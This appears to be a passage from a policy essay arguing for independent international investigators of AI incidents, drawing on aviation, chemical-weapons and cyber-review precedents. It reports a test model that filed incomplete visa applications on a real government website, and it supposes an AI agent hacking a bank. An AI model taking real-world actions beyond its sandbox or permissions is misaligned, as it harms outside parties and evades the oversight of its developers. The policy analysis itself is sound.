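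More American proposals have appeared since the summer. In September, experts called for a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). Two months later, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) described a proposal from members of both parties.

The United States has already tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that began work in 2022. While the board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, its questions led the company to correct a public account of how the hackers might have obtained a crucial key. Outsiders can therefore improve a company's account, but a government can easily end their investigation. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in the middle of their inquiry into Salt Typhoon.

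*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the White House has put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. The White House had demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. If the model had been Chinese, American officials might have suspected an attempt to get spies into the country. They would hardly have believed the Chinese defence ministry if it had called the incident an accident, and Beijing has just as little reason to believe the Pentagon.

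*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, as aviation does. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Ortega would instead have one government agency receive the reports, contain the incident and then strengthen defences against the next one. That might be quicker in an emergency, but the agency's findings about what had happened would be less convincing.

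Companies can also speak more openly if the investigators don't decide compensation. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. That seems fair, but if the investigators also decided how much the company owed, its lawyers would review every log before handing it over. A court could decide the amount instead.

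### Would the report come in time?

Most international investigations have been too slow to prevent retaliation. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week after the attack on Douma. Both strikes took place before investigators had blamed anyone.

Investigators can work faster if they are ready. UN inspectors happened to be in Damascus when rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. They confirmed the use of sarin within 26 days, although their mandate did not let them say who was responsible. The United States took 39 days to impose sanctions in the Sony case, so a standing team that worked as fast as the Ghouta inspectors could have reported before then.

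Digital evidence can be quicker to examine than a battlefield. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the intrusion in hours. A team could issue a preliminary finding within days of receiving the developer's logs, but weeks might pass before anyone knew which developer to ask, and the team could do little to shorten that delay. A late finding could still be useful because it would give a government a respectable reason to lift sanctions on an innocent state.

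### Could governments agree to create one?

In 2021, all UN members endorsed rules for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that agreement alone is not enough. A state that expects to be blamed can oppose the creation of an investigator or, if it has a Security Council veto, end the investigator's mandate. A consortium like RAND's would avoid the veto, but it could not force a company to open its records.

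The OPCW's 2018 vote suggests another way, since a treaty body can act by majority. But its members had already agreed to a ban and to inspections, and no comparable treaty exists for AI.

A proposal by Guterres could lead to an independent investigator. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The outline that allAfrica published includes independent evaluation of advanced models, but no body to investigate individual incidents. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

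He told the Security Council the next day that people trust aviation and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. That only partly explains the trust in aviation, where accident investigators get much of their information because they are not the ones assigning blame.

Friendly governments could begin without the UN. Australia and the United States could jointly investigate the Medicare breach under rules like those for air accident investigations, and publish their methods and findings. China would have no particular reason to trust their conclusions, but it could see what access OpenAI had given a foreign government and ask for the same after the next accident.
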